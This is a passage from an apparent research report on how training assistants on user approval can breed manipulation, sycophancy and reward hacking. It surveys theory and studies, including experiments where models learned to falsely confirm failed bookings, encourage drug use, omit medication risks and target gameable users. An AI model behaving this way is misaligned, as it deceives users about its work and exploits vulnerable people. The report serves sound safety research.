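# Detecting Manipulative Conversational Tactics Learned from User Feedback

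## What counts as a manipulative tactic, and how assistants are trained on feedback

Chat assistants are language models, programs that first learn to continue text by training on a very large body of human writing. Companies then train them further so that people find their replies useful. Much of this further training relies on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, or a user's decision to keep talking. These signs are easy to collect, and users often approve of good answers. But they can also approve of replies that merely leave them feeling forgiving, flattered or guilty. If they do so often enough, training may make such replies more common, although nobody taught or requested them. A conversational move that becomes more frequent in this way is a learned tactic.

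A user has twice asked an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula, and now writes, "Still wrong. I'm about to give up." The assistant answers, "I'm so sorry. You've been incredibly patient, and I feel awful about letting you down. Can we try once more?" This reply could be kind or manipulative. A kind colleague might write the same thing, because the formula was wrong, the user was patient, and another attempt is what the user needs. But the assistant also apologises when the user is most annoyed, praises the user just before a likely thumbs-down, and mentions a feeling that makes it harder to leave. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know whether the third formula works, whether the assistant apologises as warmly to a calm user with the same broken formula, and whether earlier versions of the model wrote this way.

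Manipulative cues are hard to identify even with careful labelling. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model (a language model that labels conversations) to detect eight such cues, including appeals to guilt and fear. The judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small comparison, the agreement score was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The harder set contained no replies that were obviously free of the cues, so ordinary conversation would be easier to label, though apologies and compliments tend to be borderline cases.

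### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that supplies facts for a healthcare choice with one that uses fear to push someone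 into a bad decision.

An emotional appeal is not necessarily manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can properly inform a decision, and they concede that their distinction is hard to apply in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

Deception means inducing false beliefs. It is a type of manipulation, but people can also manipulate others with true statements. For example, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who wants to keep another person off a plane can mention real recent crashes.

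Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts support. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, also counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation but is not the same, because it concerns whether a reply fits the facts, and manipulation concerns how a reply influences the user. An assistant that calls a novelist's dull chapter brilliant is sycophantic, and it also misleads the novelist who believes it. An assistant that shames a user into staying online is manipulative but not sycophantic. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy among the features that build trust and rapport, which can make a person more receptive to honest argument or to manipulation.

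Akbulut and colleagues keep this scheme and separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the person changes a belief or action in a way that harms them. This distinction leads to two measurements. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under stated conditions, and efficacy is how much an exchange with the model changes people's beliefs or actions. For example, a guilt-laden plea that every user ignores counts toward propensity but has zero efficacy.

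### Whether a model has to mean it

The 2026 wording adds that manipulation circumvents reasoning "deliberately", a word that the three 2024 conditions did not include. The researchers' cue count cannot test whether manipulation is deliberate, because a cue is present in the text regardless of what produced it. In a fuller treatment, Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use and find problems with each.

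A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. Incentives probably explain a good deal of manipulation, but a model may never discover the rewarded behaviour, and it may manipulate without an incentive by imitating manipulative text. Intent here means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Judging harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, which is difficult because people change anyway and disagree about which changes are bad.

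Covertness is an especially poor test of whether a guilt trip is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence the person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. But people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips as a classic example of why hiddenness is a useful proxy for manipulation but a bad definition of it. A definition based on impaired reasoning handles guilt trips better, since an open appeal to guilt can still keep users from considering whether they want to stay.

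Intent is even harder to establish from the outside. The formal definitions that Carroll and colleagues review mostly depend on the system's goals and its model of the world, both of which are implicit in a language model. Two models could write the same apology at the same moments, one because it predicts the user's reaction and the other because apologizing after angry messages happened to earn reward. Experiments can help distinguish these cases. If researchers block one way of influencing people and the system switches to another that preserves the influence, planning becomes a more plausible explanation. But researchers can test for a tactic without first establishing intent, because they can observe when it appears, with whom and how often, and the user is no better off if it was unplanned.

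A model's maker can still be responsible for manipulation even if the model has no intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can impute intention from the designers, the product or the user, or consider the system's foreseeable effects instead, much as negligence law does.

### How feedback becomes training

In the basic training loop OpenAI describes, a model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The update depends on the ratings and has no separate record of why a reply pleased anyone, so it can reinforce a charming apology for a wrong formula as strongly as a correct formula.

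The most established signal is the pairwise preference. An annotator reads a conversation and two possible replies, and picks one. Since nobody can do this for every reply a model writes in training, developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the choices. The usual form gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

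If two replies have equal scores, each should be chosen half the time. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring reply should be chosen about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices resemble the real ones, and the reward model can then rate replies that no person has read. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, where annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

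*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the faulty update, lists users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals that shape ChatGPT. Each thumb rates a single reply on its own, so the pairwise formula does not directly apply. Developers can instead train a model to predict the probability of a positive reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the reward model learned from a small and probably unrepresentative sample of users' reactions.

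Engagement measures don't require users to judge a reply. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave an emoji reaction, or give written feedback. They eventually kept two of these predictions, continuation and thumbs-up, to help select replies for further training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reads a finished dialogue with a mental-health chatbot called Ash and estimates the probability that the user will return. The paper treats returning as one outcome within a composite score rather than as the goal, and argues that nobody benefits clinically from a service they have left. That is a fair point, but users may also return out of dependence or guilt, and the data doesn't distinguish these returns from others.

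Finally, a language model can play the user and supply the score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Some of the simulated users were gameable, meaning that they gave positive feedback to harmful or deceptive replies. Simulation lets researchers set the users' weaknesses in advance and run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to the assistants' replies. The drawback is that the reward depends on how the model simulates a person, which may differ from how real users respond.

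These signals can favour different tactics. Users often gave hearts at the end of a chat, so training on hearts rewarded Han and colleagues' model for warm goodbyes. A measure of continued conversation would instead reward replies that make it hard for the user to say goodbye.

### Three tactics an observer can recognise

An apology is strategic if it depends on the user's displeasure rather than the model's fault, or if no correction follows it. To detect the first pattern, an investigator separately varies whether the assistant was wrong and whether the user is angry. An honest apology should depend mainly on the error. Ordinary logs mix the two factors because users are often angry when the assistant has failed, so someone has to check the answers before counting the apologies. To detect the second pattern, an investigator has to read the assistant's next attempt. One failed correction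 may just be incompetence. There is better evidence of strategy when apologies grow warmer with the user's anger but corrections become no more frequent.

Timed flattery is praise concentrated around ratings, disagreements or disclosures of failure. An assistant that calls every question brilliant is sycophantic, but it isn't timing its praise. Detecting timed flattery requires comparing the rate of praise near those moments with the rate elsewhere, for user contributions of similar quality. If quality isn't matched, deserved praise could be mistaken for timed flattery, because people can finish a piece of work, receive praise for it and rate the conversation within a minute.

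Guilt induction makes the user responsible for the model's supposed feelings. It has two observable parts: a claim that the model feels or needs something, and a link between that state and what the user does. "I'll be lonely if you log off" has both parts, while "I feel awful about letting you down" has the first and only hints at the second. Akbulut and colleagues define a wider cue, the appeal to guilt, which covers any attempt to make people feel that they have acted badly or would do so by failing to act. A chatbot that shames someone for not signing a petition fits their definition even if it mentions no feelings of its own. Counts of the wider cue therefore cannot be used as counts of guilt induction.

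### Where a tactic comes from

A manipulative tactic may come from training on feedback, a prompt that requests it, a product persona that includes it, or human text that the assistant copies. The transcript can look the same in all four cases, but the remedy differs.

A model at Meta that came to say goodbye more often is a real example of learning from feedback. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. As they gave predicted hearts more weight in training, the model said "bye" more often, though nobody had asked for this, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes repeated its farewells to users who had not tried to leave. This is good evidence of learning from feedback because the behavior earned reward and became more frequent as that reward was given more weight.

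Prompts can produce manipulation without further training. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained a manipulative cue when the prompt told it to use such cues, and 8.8% did when the prompt gave it only a covert goal of persuasion. The lower figure doesn't measure how often the model uses these cues when it has no goal of persuasion.

A persona is a standing description of a character that a company or a user writes into the product. The characters that Nie and colleagues studied came with names, traits and instructions. If the description calls for a jealous companion, a model that pleads with the user not to leave is following its instructions. Over successive versions, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A model that follows its persona more closely will plead more when the persona calls for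 it, even if training never rewarded pleading itself.

Models can pick up manipulative tactics from human writing, since novels and online arguments are full of guilt trips and tactical apologies. Carroll and colleagues note that developers would find these hard to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. Feedback training then largely changes how often a model gives replies it already produces occasionally, so a tactic learned from feedback will often have begun as one copied from human writing. Identifying a learned tactic therefore depends on finding what changed its frequency, and showing that a model could flatter before feedback training does not rule out learning.

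To answer that question, an investigator has to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, with the same prompts and persona. Ideally the checkpoints differ only in the feedback they received. Commercial releases rarely allow such a clean comparison. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data at the same time, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy that followed.

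## Why training on approval can reward manipulation

Training on user approval will make manipulative replies more common if four premises are true: training makes replies more common when they earn approval, some users approve of replies that harm or mislead them, the model can produce such replies, and nothing else in training outweighs the approval they gain. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the mathematics of training helps show how much these objections matter.

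### How training amplifies what earns reward

A policy is the rule by which a model gives each possible reply a probability. Feedback training looks for a policy π that earns a high average reward r. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, so that the model keeps its general abilities. The penalty has a strength β and multiplies the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Training then maximises:

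average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that solves this problem exactly. For a prompt x and a reply y, it is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one reply earns 0.6 more than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of exp(0.6/β), which is about 3 when β is 0.5 and about 400 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a weak penalty can therefore turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

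The same formula predicts what happens to a type of behaviour, such as flattery. Let g equal 1 when a reply contains the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy, minus its average under the old one, is:

change in rate = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Cov₀ is the covariance across replies sampled from the starting model, which is positive when replies with the behaviour tend to have larger reward factors. If the penalty is strong relative to the rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately:

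Cov₀(g, r) / β = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / β

Here p is the behaviour's starting rate, and r₁ and r₀ are the mean rewards of replies with and without it. To first order, a behaviour's growth depends on its covariance with reward, whether or not it causes the reward. If a model's warmest apologies usually accompany its best corrections, such apologies will become more frequent even if users care only about the corrections.

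One objection to the first premise is that an assistant can often earn approval harmlessly. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that in two environments where simulated users sought advice, asking the user a question raised the reward from a judge that predicted user satisfaction. The paper concludes that the reward "permits, but does not force" harm to gameable users. This is consistent with the formula, under which two replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a harmful reply becomes more likely relative to a harmless one only if it earns more reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) likewise found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the starting model. The danger is therefore greatest when no harmless reply would please the user as much as a harmful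 one, such as when someone wants to hear that a false belief is true.

### Agreement with false beliefs

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the covariance result to that case. The behaviour it studies is agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. Light training increases agreement if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative. The change is small when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

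They trace the gap to comparisons in which people choose between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. A majority for agreement isn't enough to make the gap positive, because the reward model converts choice probabilities into log-odds, where lopsided preferences have a larger effect. Suppose an agreeing reply wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth. Its average log-odds are about −0.09, so its reward is lower than the average correction's, even though people usually prefer it to nine of the ten.

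To see how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score, meaning a positive gap, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, so optimising for reward favoured correction on most prompts in this test. However, the replies used to measure the gap were generated on instruction and may differ from what a model would say unprompted.

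Stronger training can make a tactic more common even when weaker training makes it less common. In a hypothetical case, corrections always earn 0.5, while nine agreeing replies in ten earn 0.2 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 1.0. Agreement has the lower average, 0.28, and becomes less common when β is 1. When training is stronger, with β at 0.1, the charming reply's exponential factor far outweighs the others, and the odds of agreement rise about fifteenfold. A tactic that usually annoys people could therefore become more common if one version of it works very well.

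Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is:

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting replies from the starting model. Where training would have increased agreement, this holds it at its starting rate and otherwise changes the policy as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training against a detector can teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Applying the same correction to guilt trips or timed flattery would be harder still, since judge models struggle to identify borderline cases.

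### Whether users approve of replies that harm them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred an assistant that validated them unconditionally, even though sycophantic replies could worsen their judgement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide the best counter-evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three datasets of human preferences. They measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other reply, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (choices by crowdworkers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators sampled from five countries). Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often largest where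 the user was right.

These results are evidence against the idea that people reward flattery in general, but the argument only requires some people to reward it in some situations. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to feedback from ordinary users, and it showed a strong preference for agreement where agreement was least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that rewarding agreement with valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

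Users can also approve of a bad reply without wanting flattery. Williams and colleagues note that people may rate a reply before its harm appears or be unable to see what the assistant did, and that a few may deliberately encourage harmful behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that an assistant can change what its users approve of. Standard methods treat preferences as fixed, so if a conversation makes someone more dependent on reassurance and they then rate reassurance more highly, the higher rating counts as an improvement in training. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that might address this and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is overly cautious.

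Sycophancy can benefit a company even when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to users who can't judge its reliability in their field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. This is a theory of strategic reporting, and it implies that sycophancy in an AI model is not by itself evidence that training on approval caused it.

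### Two kinds of user

A simple example shows why a small number of gameable users can matter. Suppose 98% of users are ordinary and 2% are gameable. All of them ask about a bad plan, and the assistant can either say honestly that it is bad or validate it. Ordinary users rate the honest reply 0.6 and the validating reply 0.2, while gameable users rate the honest reply 0.3 and the validating reply 0.9.

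| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.594 |
| Validates everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Validates only gameable users | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.606 |

The third policy, targeting, earns the highest average reward. It harms every gameable user but raises average reward by only 0.012. If the rewards were thumbs-up rates and a company compared 10,000 conversations from before training with 10,000 from after, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.007. The company could easily mistake the change for chance, and if it did notice the change, it would see only that the assistant had become slightly more popular.

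To target gameable users, the model must distinguish them from other users, though not perfectly. Validating a user gains 0.6 in reward if the user is gameable and loses 0.4 otherwise, so it increases expected reward when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 40%. When only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be about 33 times as common among them as among other users to raise that chance to 40%. A single word would rarely be so informative, but a user's history or an explicit plea for reassurance might be. Williams and colleagues observe that paid annotators are harder to target for this reason. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general.

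If the model has no cue to tell users apart, it must treat them all alike. Validating everyone then beats honesty only when more than 40% of users are gameable, which seems very unusual. This result depends on the model having just two replies to choose from.

Real replies come in degrees. Let v be the amount of validation, from 0 for the honest reply to 1 for the validating one. If every user's approval changes in a straight line between these points, the best policy for a model without cues is still all or nothing. But ordinary users might hardly mind a little validation while strongly disliking a lot. Suppose their approval is 0.6 − 0.4v² and that of gameable users is 0.3 + 0.6v. The values at both ends are the same as before. If a share q of users is gameable, the average is now highest at:

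v = 0.75q / (1 − q)

up to a maximum of 1. The best amount of validation is about 0.015 when 2% of users are gameable, 0.19 when 20% are, and 0.5 when 40% are. There is no longer a safe zone below 40%. Any gameable minority makes it pay to give everyone a little more validation, including people who would prefer none.

A similar effect arises when the replies stay the same across varying cases. If ordinary users object to validation only when they are clearly at fault, a model that can't tell them from gameable users gains most by validating users in borderline cases first, then in cases of clearer fault as the share of gameable users grows. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found this threshold shift in an experiment where the model could not see users' goals.

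### When the reward model cannot see who is rating

The 40% threshold assumes that training averages users' ratings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training on pairwise comparisons combines their preferences differently. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the feedback. Without that information, a reward model trained in the usual way must give each reply one score that combines the views of everyone who might have rated it.

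Their main theorem is that the reward model ranks replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another candidate reply. A model fitted directly to numerical ratings instead learns the average rating. The two rankings can differ because a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not how strongly. In the two-reply example, gameable users gain more from validation than ordinary users lose, so validation wins on average ratings once gameable users exceed 40% of all users. Comparisons count each person equally, so validation wins only when gameable users exceed 50%.

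Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot to show how ignoring strength of preference can cause harm. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The low-income students lose far more than the others gain. Ignoring strength of preference hurts a minority in this example, but it can also limit the influence of a minority with extreme tastes, such as users who love being told they are always right. A developer can't tell from comparisons alone which situation applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparison data, however much there is.

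Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem, which assumes that the developer knows, for every pair of replies, the true share of people who prefer one to the other, and that the reward model can give any reply any score. They add that Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them. For an assistant, that could well mean mild flattery, which few people object to, rather than blatant validation. The theorem also applies separately to each prompt, so anything the user writes is no longer hidden if the reward model can read it. If gameable users tend to reveal themselves in conversation, the reward model can learn to give validation high scores for them and low scores for everyone else, which again rewards the assistant for targeting them.

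### Whether training can find the tactic

The formula for the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability, so a reply the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero. Even a possible reply may be too rare for training to discover. Research on reasoning gives this objection some support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that training on checkable answers did not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that more questions lost a correct solution during such training than gained one. *SAGE* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the multiplication itself, which raises rare successful answers only in proportion to their original frequency.

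A rare tactic that works on few people is especially hard to discover during training. Suppose a guilt-inducing goodbye appears once in 10,000 replies, or about ten times in 100,000 sampled replies. If only the gameable 2% of users reward it, an average of 0.2 of those ten goodbyes would reach such a user, and the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The others would reach people who dislike them, and their negative feedback would make the tactic rarer still.

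Apologies and flattery are much more common than this, because human writing is full of them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model, before any assistant training, shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after further training. That training also included imitation of example replies, so the result doesn't show that approval caused the change. It does suggest that some kinds of sycophancy are present before assistant training and others emerge later.

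Training can also reach an extreme tactic in stages. A model may never produce a full guilt trip at first, but it may sometimes write "I'll miss our chats." If users reward that, the phrase becomes more common, slightly stronger versions appear among the samples, and users can reward those too. *SimHack* (2026), a study of reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole in how developers measure success), notes that training can discover such behaviour when it is initially rare and rapidly amplify it. So the objection that a model explores too little to find manipulative tactics is stronger for elaborate tactics that need several coordinated steps than for flattery or apology, where even a mild version earns some reward.

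### Safety training and the penalty for drift

Companies usually train assistants to avoid harmful replies before or alongside training on approval. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness remained significantly safer than agents trained for helpfulness alone. This is a reason to doubt that training on approval will override earlier safety training. But *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* found that prior safety training could reduce or increase harm depending on the environment. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour emerge in a model that had already had safety training.

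The mathematics shows how both results are possible. Safety training lowers the starting probability of a harmful reply, and a large enough reward raises it again. When β is 0.1, a reward lead of 0.46 cancels a hundredfold reduction. Training might still never reach that point, because a reply that is a hundred times rarer takes, on average, a hundred times as many samples to find. Safety training probably protects less against the tactics this report covers than against, say, advice on taking drugs, because an apology or a compliment looks harmless out of context.

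The penalty for drift limits how far approval can move a model, but it gives small groups no extra protection. Because the penalty is an average over conversations, changing replies to 2% of users adds only 2% as much to it as making the same change for everyone. The reward from those users shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between penalty and reward stays the same. Suppose the starting model validates 1% of the gameable users described above. If it can recognise them, the best policy validates about 3% of them when β is 0.5 and about 80% when β is 0.1. Their share of the population doesn't change either figure, although it affects how quickly training encounters them.

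Much therefore depends on the size of β, which developers rarely publish for training on user feedback. In reasoning training, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, and *Magistral* (2025) describes removing it entirely. Both models were trained on problems with checkable answers, so neither case shows how strong a penalty companies use when training on thumbs-up ratings.

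A penalty can also fail when the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large errors are common enough, some policies can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have errors of this kind. With gameable users, training can reward a harmful reply without any extreme error. In the example, their ratings never exceed 0.9 but consistently favour the harmful reply.

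### From the best policy to a trained model

All these calculations describe the policy that would earn the most reward, but real training may stop well short of it. The formula treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for every conversation. What it learns from gameable users may therefore spread to everyone else, or honest feedback from ordinary users may suppress validation before the model learns to reserve it for gameable ones. Zhang and colleagues note a similar gap in the theory of hidden context, which predicts that a model will average over users it cannot distinguish, but not whether the model will stop telling good conduct from bad or endorse both more often. A developer might also end training before the model learns a rare tactic. Finding out which policy a model reaches requires training one on users whose weaknesses are known in advance.

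## Experiments that train models on gameable simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran the central experiment of this kind in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users with weaknesses the researchers had written into them.

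### The training loop

Each round of training begins with conversations between the current model and the simulated users. A second language model plays each user and predicts how that user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one, so a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6 make 7.4. The researchers rank the conversations by reward, treat the top sixteenth as thumbs-up feedback and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down feedback, and discard the rest. They then update the model to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, and the next round starts with fresh conversations. Training continues until the ratings level off, and the researchers test the checkpoint with the highest ratings, which is the one a company would probably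 release.

The update uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data better than methods that need pairs of replies. Williams and colleagues also tried a simpler method that imitates the best conversations and ignores the worst. It gave similar results but learned more slowly and less reliably, so the harmful behaviour doesn't seem to be specific to KTO.

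Ranking the conversations always produces a top sixteenth, even when every reply in the batch is acceptable and the ratings barely differ. In early rounds, the "good" examples may just be the replies that were slightly more indulgent than the rest, and real users might not have bothered to rate any of them. The researchers used ranking because the simulators were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

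### Four settings and what the model learned in them

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations across four settings. No situation appeared twice in the same run, so the model being trained could not earn high ratings by memorising replies to particular users.

In therapy talk, a user tells a counselling chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, theft, drink or violence, and the chatbot replies once. The simulator's instructions describe what the user wants to hear. In the overspending scenarios, a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. After training on such users, the model told a chef with a history of heroin addiction that taking the drug before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also helped a pharmacist plan to steal medication and sell it for gambling money.

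In booking assistance, a user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot's booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the failure. The simulator is told that the user doesn't like errors, so honestly reporting the problem tends to get a low rating. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had happened. The chatbot was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which may have encouraged silence. But it was also told not to give booking details that hadn't come from the tool, so the false confirmations broke its instructions.

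In the action-advice setting, the user is undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling or skipping a dose of medicine. A simulator estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Users who go ahead report that it felt wonderful, and they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and encourage the user. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much. This setting comes closest to manipulation in the strict sense, because the reward depends on changing what the user does, and the chatbot changes it by withholding information the user needs to decide.

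In political questions, a user with a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook asks for the chatbot's opinion, and the simulator prefers answers that match that outlook. The starting model already agreed with users often. After training, it agreed with even their most extreme views, and in one conversation it praised Stalin's use of force.

The table gives the average simulated rating, out of 10, before training and after training in the same setting with only gameable users.

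| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for what the user wanted to do | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning an error | False confirmations, steering users away, ignoring the failure | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | A risky choice that the user then enjoyed | Omitting risks, encouraging the choice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
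| Political questions | Agreement with the user's outlook | Strong agreement, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These satisfaction figures are a poor guide to harm. In action advice, the rating rose by only 1.15 points, yet the model became far more likely to talk users into the risky choice. To measure harm directly, Williams and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge, but in action advice they counted how often the simulated user made the risky choice. By these measures, harmful conversations became much more common in all four settings.

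The starting model rarely behaved harmfully except when giving action advice, and KTO finds new behaviour only by sampling replies at random. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This is good evidence against the objection that safety training makes harmful replies too rare for feedback training to find. The model probably reached these replies in stages, each slightly less cautious and slightly better rated than the last.

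Some of what the model learned carried over to settings it wasn't trained in. The version trained on action advice scored 7.68 in booking assistance, compared with 2.91 for the starting model, because it consistently lied that bookings had succeeded. The version trained on therapy talk scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the version trained on them. However, gameable therapy users rated the starting model 4.30, the version trained on booking assistance 3.87, and the version trained on political questions only 4.54. A developer therefore can't assume that a tactic learned in one product will stay there, or that it will spread to every other product.

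### When only 2% of users are gameable

Every user in these runs was gameable. That is a fair assumption for booking assistance because, as Carroll explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, even sensible users cannot check the chatbot's claim at the time. The assumption is much less plausible for therapy talk, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth above encouragement to do something they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and ordinary users. The ordinary users wanted the chatbot to discourage the harmful behaviour.

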